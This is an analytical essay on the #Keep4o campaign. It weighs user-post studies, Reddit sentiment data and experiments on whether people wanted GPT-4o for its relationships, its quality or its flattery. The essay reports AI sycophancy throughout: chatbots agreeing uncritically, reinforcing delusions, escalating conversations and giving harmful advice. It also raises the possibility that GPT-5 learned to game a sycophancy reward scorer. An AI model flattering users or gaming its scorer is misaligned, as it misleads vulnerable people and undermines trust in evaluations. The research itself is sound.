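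If that is what happened, the 13% has little to do with work. At least 136 of the 192 posts are in the instrumental group only because they were coded as Personal Relevance, since the other two codes cover at most 56. A user who wrote that GPT-4o made her feel clever would count as dependent on a tool. Posts about productivity made up 3.7% of the sample, or about 2% counting only those both coders agreed on.

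Of the categories either researcher counted, Personal Relevance comes closest to identifying people who missed being validated. It appeared in 9.6% of posts, more than twice as many as productivity. But it is too broad to measure flattery, because its definition also covers respectful replies, a model that remembers earlier conversations, and versatility across tasks. The coders also applied it inconsistently, agreeing on fewer than a quarter of the 167 posts that at least one of them marked.

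But practical complaints were probably more common than 3.7%. None of the ten codes covered posts that said GPT-5 wrote badly or that OpenAI had taken away a choice, though Lai discusses both complaints under instrumental dependency. One user wrote that GPT-4o and o3 were "so much more creative than GPT-5". This is a judgement about quality, and would fit the productivity code only if a coder took it to mean that the user depended on the model for creative work. Of the 1,482 posts, 871 had none of the ten codes, and complaints like this are presumably among them.

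The share of posts about attachment depends on what counts as attachment. Companionship Attribution, the code closest to a bond with a particular companion, applied to 22.5% of posts by the published count and 14.5% if both coders had to agree. Reverse Tool Perception, which covers posts that described the model as more than a tool, applied to 33%, or 29% if both coders had to agree. Such posts don't necessarily show attachment, since someone could call GPT-4o "the only model that still feels human" without regarding it as a friend. Lai's readers separately scored outright complaints about losing a choice, which were about as common as Companionship Attribution and far less common than Reverse Tool Perception.

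Lai reports that the two coders agreed 94.9% of the time on average. This figure is inflated because most posts lack any given code, and two people who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure that stays high when a category is rare, averaged 0.93. Cohen's kappa, which tends to be lower in such cases, averaged about 0.51. The coders agreed well about which posts treated the model as more than a tool (a kappa of 0.81) and poorly about Personal Relevance, the code that includes validation (0.35). The most common relational codes are therefore more reliable than Personal Relevance.

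### The reasons Wu counted

Wu asked whether each post gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to its removal. Of the 57,419 posts with enough text to interpret, 22,879 gave a reason. A post could have at most two reasons. Wu reports each reason as a share of those 22,879 posts. The last column below shows the share recalculated out of all 57,419.

| Reason | Posts | Share of posts giving a reason | Share of all interpretable posts |
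|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and relational continuity | 8,403 | 36.73% | 14.6% |
| Interaction style and response quality | 7,002 | 30.60% | 12.2% |
| User rights and legitimacy | 6,691 | 29.25% | 11.7% |
| Lack of equivalent alternatives | 6,448 | 28.18% | 11.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 5,763 | 25.19% | 10.0% |
| Personalised support and collaborative history | 2,597 | 11.35% | 4.5% |
| Other | 365 | 1.60% | 0.6% |

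More than a third of the posts that gave a reason cited trust or a relationship, but these were only about one in seven of all the posts. The larger figure is the better guide to motives if the people who gave no reason had much the same reasons as those who did, which may not be true. Someone who posted only "Bring back 4o!" could be a novelist, someone grieving a companion or someone joining a popular hashtag campaign.

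Wu's rules also make attachment look rarer than Lai's do. Wu doesn't count grief or longing alone as a reason, so "I miss 4o" doesn't qualify. The writer has to indicate what she lost, such as emotional support she trusted. One person Lai quotes wrote "I am in full grief mode today" and said farewell to a companion. If the post had been only that quoted sentence, Wu would have counted it among the 60% without a reason. This may partly explain why Wu's 14.6% is so far below Lai's 27%, though the samples also differ in language and period. Wu reports the reasons for all eight months together, so the totals can't show whether people wrote less about relationships over time.

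The second reason in the table, interaction style, is the hardest to interpret. It includes warmth, humour, empathy and tone, but also creativity and an understanding of context. A novelist who misses GPT-4o's metaphors and a lonely user who misses its jokes are both counted here, so the count doesn't show how many users miss the model's warmth and how many miss its writing.

Which explanation comes out ahead also depends on how the reasons are grouped. Many posts gave two reasons, so Wu coded 37,269 reasons in all. Wu groups interaction style with trust and relationships, and this is the largest group, with 41% of the reasons. But someone who thinks campaigners were defending a better product could group interaction style with the lack of alternatives and personalised support. That group would have 43%, leaving relationships with 23%. Rights and public value together have 33% either way.

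The reasons often overlapped. Of the posts that cited personalised support or a history of working together, 63% also cited trust or a relationship. Only 970 posts, about 4% of those giving a reason, cited this kind of help without citing trust or a relationship. Of the posts about interaction style, 42% also cited trust or a relationship. In total, 12,461 posts, or 54% of those giving a reason, cited GPT-4o's interaction style, trust or a relationship with it, or both.

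Wu has published only preliminary checks on the coding. Five language models and one person, who had not helped write the definitions, coded the reasons given in the same 200 posts. Agreement between the person and the majority of the models, measured by kappa, was 0.80 for the lack of alternatives and 0.73 for public value. It was lower for the reasons that matter most here: 0.62 for trust and relationships, 0.59 for rights, 0.58 for interaction style and 0.52 for personalised support. On average, the person and the models shared about 72% of the labels that either of them gave a post.

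That is good enough to conclude that relationships and interaction style were both common reasons, but not to be sure that relationships were more common, since the two totals differ by only 1,401 posts. On trust and relationships, the models also agreed with one another better than with the person (0.76 against 0.62). Language models may share a way of reading emotional posts that people don't. If so, adding more models to the check would make the coding look reliable without making it more accurate.

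### The campaign's count of the same posts

In its May 2026 case file, the #Keep4o Community also reports an analysis of 61,846 posts on X from August 2025 to March 2026. The number of posts, hashtag, platform and period all match Wu's, so the two analyses evidently cover the same posts and should not count as independent findings.

The coding in the case file differs from Wu's, however, so comparing the two tests how much the results depend on the categories. A trusted relationship is the most common reason in the case file, with 4,951 posts, or 36%. Wu has 8,403 posts in the corresponding category, or 37%. The shares are almost identical even though Wu found 70% more such posts, because Wu also found many more posts that gave any reason. The shares differ more for the failure of other models to replace GPT-4o, which accounts for 18% of reasons in the case file and 28% of posts in Wu.

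Relationships rank first in both versions, even though the campaign would rather stress accountability. But revising the definitions substantially changed both the number of posts about relationships and the share that complained about replacements.

### Where a taste for flattery would appear

Suppose a campaigner writes, "4o always told me my chapters were worth finishing. I wrote half a novel with it, and GPT-5 can't help me write the rest." Lai's coders could mark this as Personal Relevance and productivity, so it would count as instrumental dependency. Under Wu's definitions, it would probably count as a history of collaboration and a lack of equivalent alternatives. She might also miss the praise, but neither result would show that.

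Wu's definitions mention sycophancy only as a label that users reject, under the demand to end stigma. If a user writes that she loved how GPT-4o always took her side, her post has no category of its own and would probably go under interaction style or trust. Wu's counts therefore don't show how many users liked being flattered.

Wu's table has no category for flattery, so campaigners can't cite it to show that flattery didn't matter to them. The 7,002 posts about interaction style fall in a category that includes humour and creativity, so critics can't assume those posts are about flattery either.

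A new category would help only a little. It would show how many posts praise GPT-4o for always agreeing or for making the writer feel brilliant, but a coder who sees only the post can't tell whether GPT-4o's praise of the writer was deserved.

### Reddit posts from outside the campaign

Nearly everyone who uses the hashtag #keep4o has taken a side. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) covers a much broader group. It uses 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about chatbots, dated October 2022 to December 2025. More than two-thirds of the posts came from r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI. The 20 forums do not include r/chatgptcomplaints or the forum for people with AI partners.

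The researchers compared posts about a company's models before and after each release, using the 46 days on either side for OpenAI. A language model labelled each post as positive, negative or neutral towards the chatbot it mentioned. After OpenAI released GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5, which the researchers describe as the strongest negative shift for any OpenAI release. To check the labels, three people labelled 150 posts themselves. The model matched their majority view fairly well, scoring 0.82 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy.

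So dislike of GPT-5 extended well beyond the campaign, to people who had no reason to care about GPT-4o. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, the share of negative posts fell by 4.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts rose by 3.1. Opinion partly recovered with the new release, but these changes are measured against the weeks just before it, when ChatGPT was already routing sensitive conversations to other models.

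GPT-4o's release in May 2024 hardly changed the mood. The positive share fell by 1.8 percentage points and the negative share rose by 1.6, differences small enough to be chance. Many posters were annoyed that they couldn't yet use the voice and video features from OpenAI's demonstration. If people had loved the model for qualities that were obvious at once, its release should have pleased more of them. Perhaps they came to love it through long use. They may also have loved a later version, because OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly and its most flattering updates came in 2025.

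The researchers also tried to measure what the posts were about. A language model read the posts in 365 batches and proposed themes for each, which the researchers call concepts. They merged the duplicates into a list of 236 and measured how often each appeared before and after a release. These were the largest changes around the two GPT-5 releases:

| Release | Concepts that became more common (percentage points) | Concepts that became less common (percentage points) |
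|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Declining performance (+9.3); disappointment after hype (+8.8); expectations about versions and downgrades (+7.4); removed features (+6.8); inconsistent behaviour (+5.9) | Personal companion (−4.1); missing or changed features that users had expected (−4.1); creative collaboration (−4.1); trust and safety concerns (−3.3); emotional sentiment and trust (−3.3) |
| GPT-5.1 | Technical frustrations (+4.5); ethics and bias (+3.8); frustration with moderation (+3.5); reliability (+3.2); trust and hallucination (+3.0) | Limitations and censorship (−10.6); trust and reliability (−10.5); removed features (−9.2); emotional engagement with the model as if human (−7.8); comparisons between models (−6.9) |

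Outside the hashtag, people apparently complained that GPT-5 performed badly and wrote less about companions than before. At first sight, this counts against the view that users were defending a relationship. The fall in posts about creative collaboration would also count against the view that they were defending writing quality, although people who have stopped enjoying a collaboration might well write about it less.

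But the concept figures are much less reliable than the figures for positive and negative posts. Checking every post against all 236 concepts would have been expensive, so the software checked each post only against the concepts that came out of its own batch, about 13 on average. If a batch didn't produce "personal companion", the software couldn't count any post in that batch under that concept.

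The results suggest that this badly distorted the comparison. "Emotional sentiment and trust" covers any post that conveys an emotional attitude to the model. The researchers used a special statistical test for comparisons involving fewer than five posts, and they used it here, which implies that fewer than five of the 9,106 posts from the weeks after GPT-5's release were counted in this category. People on r/ChatGPT were openly mourning GPT-4o in those weeks, so many posts must have fitted it, and the software presumably never checked them.

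Something similar seems to have happened around GPT-5.1. Complaints about limitations and censorship fell by 10.6 points, to almost nothing, while frustration with moderation, which is nearly the same complaint, rose by 3.5. At least part of this shift is probably the same grievance recorded under a different name. All the changes in the table are statistically significant, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out a fault in how the software assigned the concepts.

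The fall in "personal companion" therefore doesn't show that ordinary Reddit users were less attached to GPT-4o than campaigners were. After reading samples of the posts, Rahimzadeh and colleagues interpret the backlash as a reaction to losing both a familiar companion and working habits. In one post, which they paraphrase to protect its writer, a user missed GPT-4o's criticism of fiction, which picked up symbolism, irony and subtext without being asked, and complained that GPT-5 pretended to have read the story. Another user thought GPT-5.1 looked like GPT-4o but lacked its soul.

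Flattery is missing here as well. The researchers publish definitions for about 50 of their concepts, and none concerns praise or agreement.

### Whose reasons these are

Fortune estimated from OpenAI's figure of 0.1% that about 100,000 people still used GPT-4o daily in early 2026. The campaigners' figure for ChatGPT's users would put that number as high as 800,000. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts over eight months. Even if each account belonged to a different person who still used GPT-4o daily, at most about one in 16 of the model's remaining daily users posted under the hashtag, or fewer than one in 120 by the larger estimate.

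The people who posted may well differ from those who didn't. Someone who lost a companion has a personal story to tell, and a hashtag full of similar stories makes it easier to tell. Someone whose prompts stopped working might complain to a colleague, fix the prompts and never learn that there was a campaign. If so, the counts overstate how common attachment was among GPT-4o's users. They could also understate it, if people with companions kept quiet for fear of ridicule.

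The #Keep4o Community describes a much larger campaign than these samples show, with more than 300,000 posts in its first three weeks and over a million in total. Lai's search, which was meant to return every public English post with the hashtag, found 1,482 in nine days. Other users reposted these fewer than five times each on average, so reposts would add only about 7,000. Nearly all the rest would have to be in other languages or lack the hashtag. The campaign may be counting something broader, but its total doesn't show how many people took part.

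Much of the other evidence about campaigners comes from the same people. Duchesne and Xu advertised their accessibility survey under #keep4o, and the founder of the 4o Resonance Library collected testimonials partly on X. If the survey, the testimonials and the posts all describe a trusted relationship, this may only be because the same few thousand people contributed to all three. A random sample of people who used GPT-4o in the summer of 2025 would be much more informative, especially if it included those who switched to GPT-5 and thought no more about it.

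## Whether people recognise flattery as what they like

Hardly any campaigners say they miss GPT-4o's flattery, but this is weak evidence against the flattery view. Users who believed the praise would probably write that GPT-4o understood them, or that they trusted it. Trust and interaction style are the two most common reasons in Wu's count, but users who just found the model perceptive would give the same reasons.

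People are also often poor at describing what they like. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), a study of how people tell AI agents what they want, participants conveyed their preferences more accurately by making choices than by writing instructions, and often didn't realise which method worked better for them. With flattery, people have a motive to misdescribe what they like. Du, Lyu and colleagues argue in *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) that people want to preserve their sense of self-worth, and so may respond to a flattering chatbot as they would to a flattering person.

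Experiments can partly get round this by recording which chatbot people choose and only then asking them why.

### A choice between three chatbots

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) recruited 500 American adults through Prolific, a site that pays research participants. Each participant described a personal situation they wanted advice on and discussed it briefly with three chatbots, called Model A, B and C, in random order. They then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to.

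All three chatbots ran on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, with identical instructions about tone, formatting and conversational style. The researchers told the sycophantic chatbot to agree with and support the user's views. They gave the neutral chatbot no instructions about whether to agree, but because language models tend to affirm people anyway, they had a model remove any validating language from its draft replies. The challenging chatbot had the same instructions as the neutral one, plus a hidden earlier exchange in which a user asked it to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning.

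The sycophantic chatbot won 273 of the 500 votes, or 54.6%. The published test statistic implies that the other two got 125 and 102. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a detectable difference.

People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but not detectably more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective.

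This is good evidence that agreement can make people feel understood. The sycophantic chatbot was the same model as the others, and people told it about the same problem, so it had no obvious advantage in understanding anyone. The one complication is that the neutral chatbot's replies were edited. "It makes sense that you're hurt, he forgot your birthday two years running" is validating, but it also shows attention to what the person said. If the editing removed sentences like that, the neutral chatbot's replies showed less attention as well as less agreement.

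The result is weaker evidence that people like undeserved praise, because Ibrahim and colleagues define sycophancy as active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning, whether or not the user is right. Some participants were presumably right, and a chatbot that told them so wasn't flattering them.

The majority is also smaller than it first appears. Ibrahim and colleagues compare 54.6% with the third that each chatbot would get by chance, but participants who disliked flattery could choose between the other two chatbots. Roughly speaking, a little under half of the participants wanted a chatbot that didn't take their side.

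In the first of two earlier studies, the same researchers asked 228 people to rate how much different kinds of support would matter in a conversation about a personal problem, either with someone close to them or with a chatbot. People rated understanding, care and recognition of their strengths as much more important from a person than from a chatbot, but there was no detectable difference for practical advice. In the second study, another 391 people talked to either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher on emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and on recognising their strengths (by 0.73), but no better on practical advice.

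People in one study said they looked mainly to other people for emotional support, while most people in the other study chose the chatbot that was best at providing it. This looks like a gap between why people say they use chatbots and what they prefer when they choose one. But because the studies had different participants, they don't show that any particular person misjudged what they wanted.

### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

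A preference after three messages might wear off. To study a longer period, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had up to 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering or had already done something of doubtful wisdom, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Uncritical support was therefore more likely to be undeserved than in the choice experiment.

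People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it than people with the neutral one, and the difference grew over the three weeks even though the chatbots remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. The sycophantic group also found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. By the end, they were nearly as likely to turn to the chatbot for personal advice as to close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale.

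Their satisfaction with their social lives was slightly lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent about as much time with other people. The researchers had registered this measure in advance as exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the main results. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot led participants to expect that being understood by a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort. They also felt slightly more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough.

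Over three weeks, the sycophantic chatbot did not make people feel more understood by other humans than the neutral one did. The #keep4o movement claims that most users gained human connection through GPT-4o. That could still be true of the disabled and ill users behind the movement, because the experiment sampled American adults in general.

The growing sense of being understood is probably the most interesting result for understanding the campaign to keep retired models. It suggests how a liking for agreement could turn into something more like a bond, without the shared history that companion users value so much. However, three weeks of paid conversations are very different from a year with a named companion.

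### How much agreement people want

Other experiments have also found that people prefer sycophantic chatbots, but mostly in comparison with hostile ones. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers told one version to treat the user's conduct as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified. People who got the approving version rated its replies 9% higher for quality and said they were more likely to use it again, by 13%. (Cheng and Lee also worked on the three-chatbot experiment, so the two studies aren't entirely independent.)

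Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. The topics included gun rights and abortion, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. Participants consistently chose chatbots that validated their beliefs over chatbots that challenged them. Most people would rather talk to someone who supports them than to someone who argues against them, so these results don't show that people want more agreement than they deserve.

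Some participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues called the sycophantic version of the chatbot "objective" or "fair", or praised its "honest assessment". People who talked to this version mentioned objectivity about as often as people who talked to the disapproving one. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants enjoyed the validating chatbots because of the validation, but considered them unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

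This is probably the best evidence that people can like flattery without recognising it. Anyone who thinks she was right will regard a chatbot that agrees with her as fair, and the researchers had told this one to agree whatever she said. Nobody independently judged who had been right in the live conversations, so the chatbot was presumably sometimes right to approve. But a user couldn't have told from her own conversation whether she deserved its approval.

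In the version of their study published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the apparent source of flattery matters. They gave 801 people the same kinds of replies to an imagined quarrel and told them the replies came from either a person or an AI. Replies that took their side made people feel more in the right, and the supposed source made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that people respond to flattery from a chatbot much as they do to flattery from a person.

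In two experiments that used an ordinary chatbot as the comparison, extra sycophancy brought no benefit. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of a small OpenAI model. An "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. Another had no special instructions, and the other two were sycophantic to different degrees.

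People rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. They rated their satisfaction with the objective version at 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. The sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one, which was already very agreeable. In separate tests, the ordinary version took the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, while an even-handed model would do so about half the time.

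Naveed and Fain contrast these ratings with an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. What people said they wanted clearly differed from what they approved of, but they may have disliked something other than the disagreement. The instructions changed both the tone of the replies and how often the model agreed, and Naveed and Fain say they can't separate the two effects.

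They also had 198 people revise emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and detected no difference in the quality of the final emails. A person could not have told from her final email that the feedback was flattering.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much of $3 to share with a stranger. Before deciding, participants sometimes talked for about three minutes with a chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT, or with one given extra instructions to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Afterwards, they said whether they wanted the same chatbot again or a different one. They had a reason to answer honestly because they knew the researchers would act on the answer for a few of them.

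People liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, and the last could be due to chance, but nothing indicated that people wanted more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that ordinary chatbots may already flatter people about as much as users like. In their experiment, 62% of the points that the ordinary chatbot raised supported what the participant was already inclined to do.

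This suggests that people want a chatbot to be on their side up to a point, beyond which they stop caring or become mildly annoyed. The April 2025 complaints about GPT-4o fit this pattern. If this is right, flattery could explain the dislike of GPT-5 only if GPT-5 flattered users less than they were used to. That is possible, since according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o*, OpenAI reduced sycophantic responses from 14.5% to under 6% with the new model.

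### Blind comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5

If people still prefer GPT-4o when they don't know which model they are reading, loyalty to the name and anger at OpenAI can't be the reason. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, ran a blind test after GPT-5 came out. It paid 490 people to write 850 personal prompts, such as venting or requests for sensitive life advice. The version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT and the chat version of GPT-5 both answered each prompt, under random labels.

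The raters preferred GPT-4o in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in 43%, and rated the rest as ties. Surge AI describes this as a "clear preference", which is too strong. If the two models were equally popular, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight. The raters also judged only opening replies, and GPT-4o's appeal may have depended on long conversations.

Surge AI's raters flagged GPT-4o's replies as sycophantic 9% of the time and GPT-5's 2% of the time. Some of GPT-4o's other replies may still have contained flattery, because raters were asked to mark sycophancy as a problem, and a rater who believed and enjoyed a compliment would not have seen one. In one flagged reply, GPT-4o told a man who had asked for help after little success at dating that he was "worthy of love, just as you are". The rater preferred GPT-5's reply, which suggested asking trusted friends for feedback.

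VentureBeat reported on another test, a website where anyone could compare pairs of answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 and find out at the end which model they had preferred. Among people who posted their results on social media, a slight majority preferred GPT-5. This is very weak evidence, because people chose whether to take the test and whether to post their results, and surprising results are more fun to share.

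The site's anonymous creator also told both models to write short answers without formatting, because otherwise people could easily tell which was which. This kept the test blind, but it probably removed some of what people liked about GPT-4o, such as its long, expansive replies.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, half of the chatbots ran on GPT-4o and half on the later GPT-5.2, and participants didn't know which they had. They rated GPT-5.2 more useful by 0.18 points and more enjoyable by 0.12, and were 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to want it again. The sample is large and the preference is clear, but participants weren't venting about personal problems, and GPT-4o ran on the researchers' instructions rather than ChatGPT's.

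The two results conflict less than they seem to, because GPT-4o did best on personal subjects, where raters may have wanted comfort, and worst on decisions, where they wanted help. But neither experiment recruited campaigners, and someone who fought for GPT-4o for a year may value something that a paid rater would hardly notice. A blind test of campaigners that used their own prompts, included long conversations and kept the formatting would be more informative, although many of them would probably recognise GPT-4o within a few lines.

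### Users who notice the flattery

Plenty of people recognise flattery, and many of them resent it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched Reddit's r/ChatGPT for 73 words and phrases related to sycophancy for their paper *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. They collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments written by about 54,000 users in the second half of 2025, and read selected discussions closely to identify themes.

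Some users detected ChatGPT's flattery by testing it. One suggested deliberately weak startup plans, and it supported them all. Others compared its answers with those of Claude or Gemini, or asked the same question in different ways and saw its answer change. Many wrote instructions telling it to challenge them, and some learned to skip the compliments.

These users make it harder to claim that people in general can't tell when a chatbot is flattering them. But the study's search terms favoured people who had noticed, since users who took the compliments at face value had no reason to write about sycophancy. The study therefore can't show how many people were fooled. One user described being convinced that a project would succeed, then realising that their confidence came from ChatGPT's flattery and losing all motivation to continue. Before they realised this, they would presumably have praised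 ChatGPT's judgement.

Users who notice flattery can also be wrong about which version of a model produced it. One wrote that GPT-4o was objective in April 2025 and became sycophantic after May, which is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's account. Users also accused GPT-5 of sycophancy. Someone with health anxiety complained that it agreed with everything and gave illness statistics without question, which made the anxiety worse. That is arguably obedience rather than flattery, but it shows that some users found the newer model no more willing to push back.

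Some people who noticed the behaviour did not want it to stop. People dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation often sought affirmation from ChatGPT, and some said it had saved their lives. A self-described mental health practitioner defended GPT-4o for telling struggling people that asking for help took courage. Another user compared its manner to "unconditional positive regard", the psychologist Carl Rogers's term for a therapist's acceptance of a client. One user said outright that they liked a lot of affirmation.

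People like this could know that they want GPT-4o for its affirmation and still sincerely deny that they want flattery. They would say the model was kind to people who needed kindness.

Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.96% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and 9.46% expressed serious concerns about it. They counted words from lists, a method that can't reliably identify what a feeling is about, so I wouldn't conclude that opinion was evenly divided.

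### What would distinguish flattery from understanding

When a campaigner says that GPT-4o understood her, she may be right, or she may have mistaken agreement for insight. Comments from two of Surge AI's raters show how hard it is to tell. One felt that GPT-4o had "intuited the vulnerability" in a prompt and answered like a friend. Another, who only wanted practical advice, complained that it had assumed the subject was highly sensitive and padded its reply. GPT-4o may have read the first rater well and the second badly, or it may have treated nearly everyone as fragile and been right about some of them.

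Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying agreement and accuracy independently. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she won't invite her brother to her wedding because he is always late. She has told the researchers privately that what really hurts is that he never visited her in hospital, but her message to the chatbot only hints at this. One reply says, "You're right, lateness is disrespectful, and you deserve better." Another says, "You mention the hospital twice. Is this really about his being late? I'd talk to him before leaving him out." People in her position who say the first reply shows a better understanding of them are mistaking agreement for understanding, while those who choose the second can recognise attention even when it comes with disagreement.

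The same method would work on GPT-4o and GPT-5. Campaigners could supply their own messages and private notes, and independent readers could check which model's replies reflected more of what was in the notes. If GPT-4o's did, its defenders would have good grounds for saying they lost a model that understood them better. If GPT-5's replies reflected just as much and campaigners still felt less understood by it, GPT-4o's tendency to agree with them would be a likelier explanation, though tone could matter too.

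Another test would be to show people the flattery. In one benchmark, Naveed and Fain gave their chatbots 1,591 quarrels, each told once from each side. The version without special instructions told both parties they weren't in the wrong in 25% of the quarrels, and the most sycophantic version did so in 63%. Someone campaigning to keep GPT-4o could tell it about a quarrel with her brother, then see what it says when he tells the story. If it takes his side just as warmly and she stops feeling understood, the flattery worked only because she hadn't noticed it. If she still wants the model back, she may be like the practitioner on Reddit, who knew what GPT-4o was doing and thought it helped.

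## Whether GPT-4o's warmth can be separated from its flattery

A user can want GPT-4o back for its kindness but not its flattery. If a developer can build a chatbot that is as warm as GPT-4o but disagrees when it should, OpenAI could satisfy that user without bringing back the flattery. If the two can't be separated, keeping GPT-4o means keeping its flattery too, even if its defenders want only the warmth.

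### Praise, agreement, validation and silence

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is sick of pills, has stopped taking her blood pressure tablets because her readings are now normal, and would like some low-salt recipes. The chatbot could praise her ("You know your body so well"). It could agree with her that "if your readings are normal, you don't need the tablets", which is false, since the tablets are probably why the readings are normal. It could validate her feeling by saying, truthfully, "It's tedious to take pills every day when you feel fine." Or it could do none of these and just give her good recipes, without mentioning the tablets. That reply wouldn't flatter her, but it would fail to push back, which could harm her as much as agreeing would.

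Researchers disagree about which of these to count as sycophancy. OpenAI counted "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" as well as flattery in its account of the April 2025 update. ELEPHANT, one of the benchmarks used in *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), treats validating the user's emotions as a form of sycophancy, along with answering indirectly and uncritically accepting the user's framing. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) object in *FIGS* that such tests can penalise a model for warranted kindness. Their own benchmark scores sycophancy separately from "calibrated validation", which means acknowledging the user's feelings without exaggerating them or overriding the user's decisions. The remark about tedious pills would probably count against a model on ELEPHANT and in its favour on FIGS.

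### How GPT-4o compares with its successors

The fall in sycophancy that VentureBeat reported comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages that could elicit a bad response, the standard version of GPT-5 had a sycophancy score a little over a third as high as GPT-4o's. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. If a similar scorer graded the tests, part of the improvement may only mean that GPT-5 had learned to score well with it. A single score also can't show which of praise, agreement or validation fell.

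*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured several behaviours separately. It used 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another language model played a trusting, open-minded user. The opening messages covered topics such as vaccine conspiracies, personal signs hidden in everyday noise, and poorly thought-out scientific theories. Each model had 14 conversations in ChatGPT and 14 through the API. Two research assistants graded every reply, scoring each instance of a behaviour from 1 to 3 for strength. The table shows the average total score per reply.

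| Behaviour | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | GPT-5 in ChatGPT | GPT-4o through the API | GPT-5 through the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing a delusion | 3.57 | 1.06 | 6.59 | 1.02 |
| Escalating the story or the emotional tone | 1.73 | 0.28 | 3.01 | 0.11 |
| Overt praise or sycophancy | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| Harmful advice | 0.44 | 0.14 | 1.12 | 0.06 |
| Pushing back | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
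| Referring the user to outside help | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.50 |

In ChatGPT, GPT-5 still praised users fairly often, though only about half as much as GPT-4o did. The drop was larger for reinforcing delusions, which it did less than a third as much, and for escalating, which it did about a sixth as much. It pushed back only slightly more, and that difference could easily be chance.

In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo, and then a fake internal response denying everything. Such offers are dangerous for someone sliding into paranoia but might delight someone writing a thriller. A novelist who complains that GPT-5 no longer builds on her ideas may have noticed the same change the graders recorded as an improvement.

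The two models also behaved similarly for the first few turns, then diverged in the second half of the conversations. A blind test of opening replies, like the one Surge AI ran, would miss most of this difference.

The figures are rougher than the table suggests. The two assistants agreed poorly about sycophancy (kappa 0.20) and better about delusion reinforcement (0.48). Assistants copied the messages into ChatGPT by hand, so they presumably knew which model they were grading. ChatGPT had also begun to route some sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o that autumn, which may be why "GPT-4o" referred people to outside help 40 times as much in ChatGPT as through the API. If so, the ChatGPT column makes GPT-4o look better than it was.

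GPT-5 also changed between August and October. In mid-August, a benchmark found that it showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. When Kirgis and colleagues tested it through the API in early October, using the same opening messages, it showed more good behaviour than bad. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, which may explain the reversal. So the people who rejected GPT-5 in August were rejecting a model that still went along with users a good deal, though less than GPT-4o did.

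None of these figures measures warmth. Keeman and Keeman (2026) came closer in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, which tested the campaigners' claim that newer models had lost their empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six in which the user treats the chatbot as a companion. The scenarios include panic attacks, a romantic approach to the chatbot and a 17-year-old who self-harms. GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini each went through every conversation five times, and a language model scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six measures.

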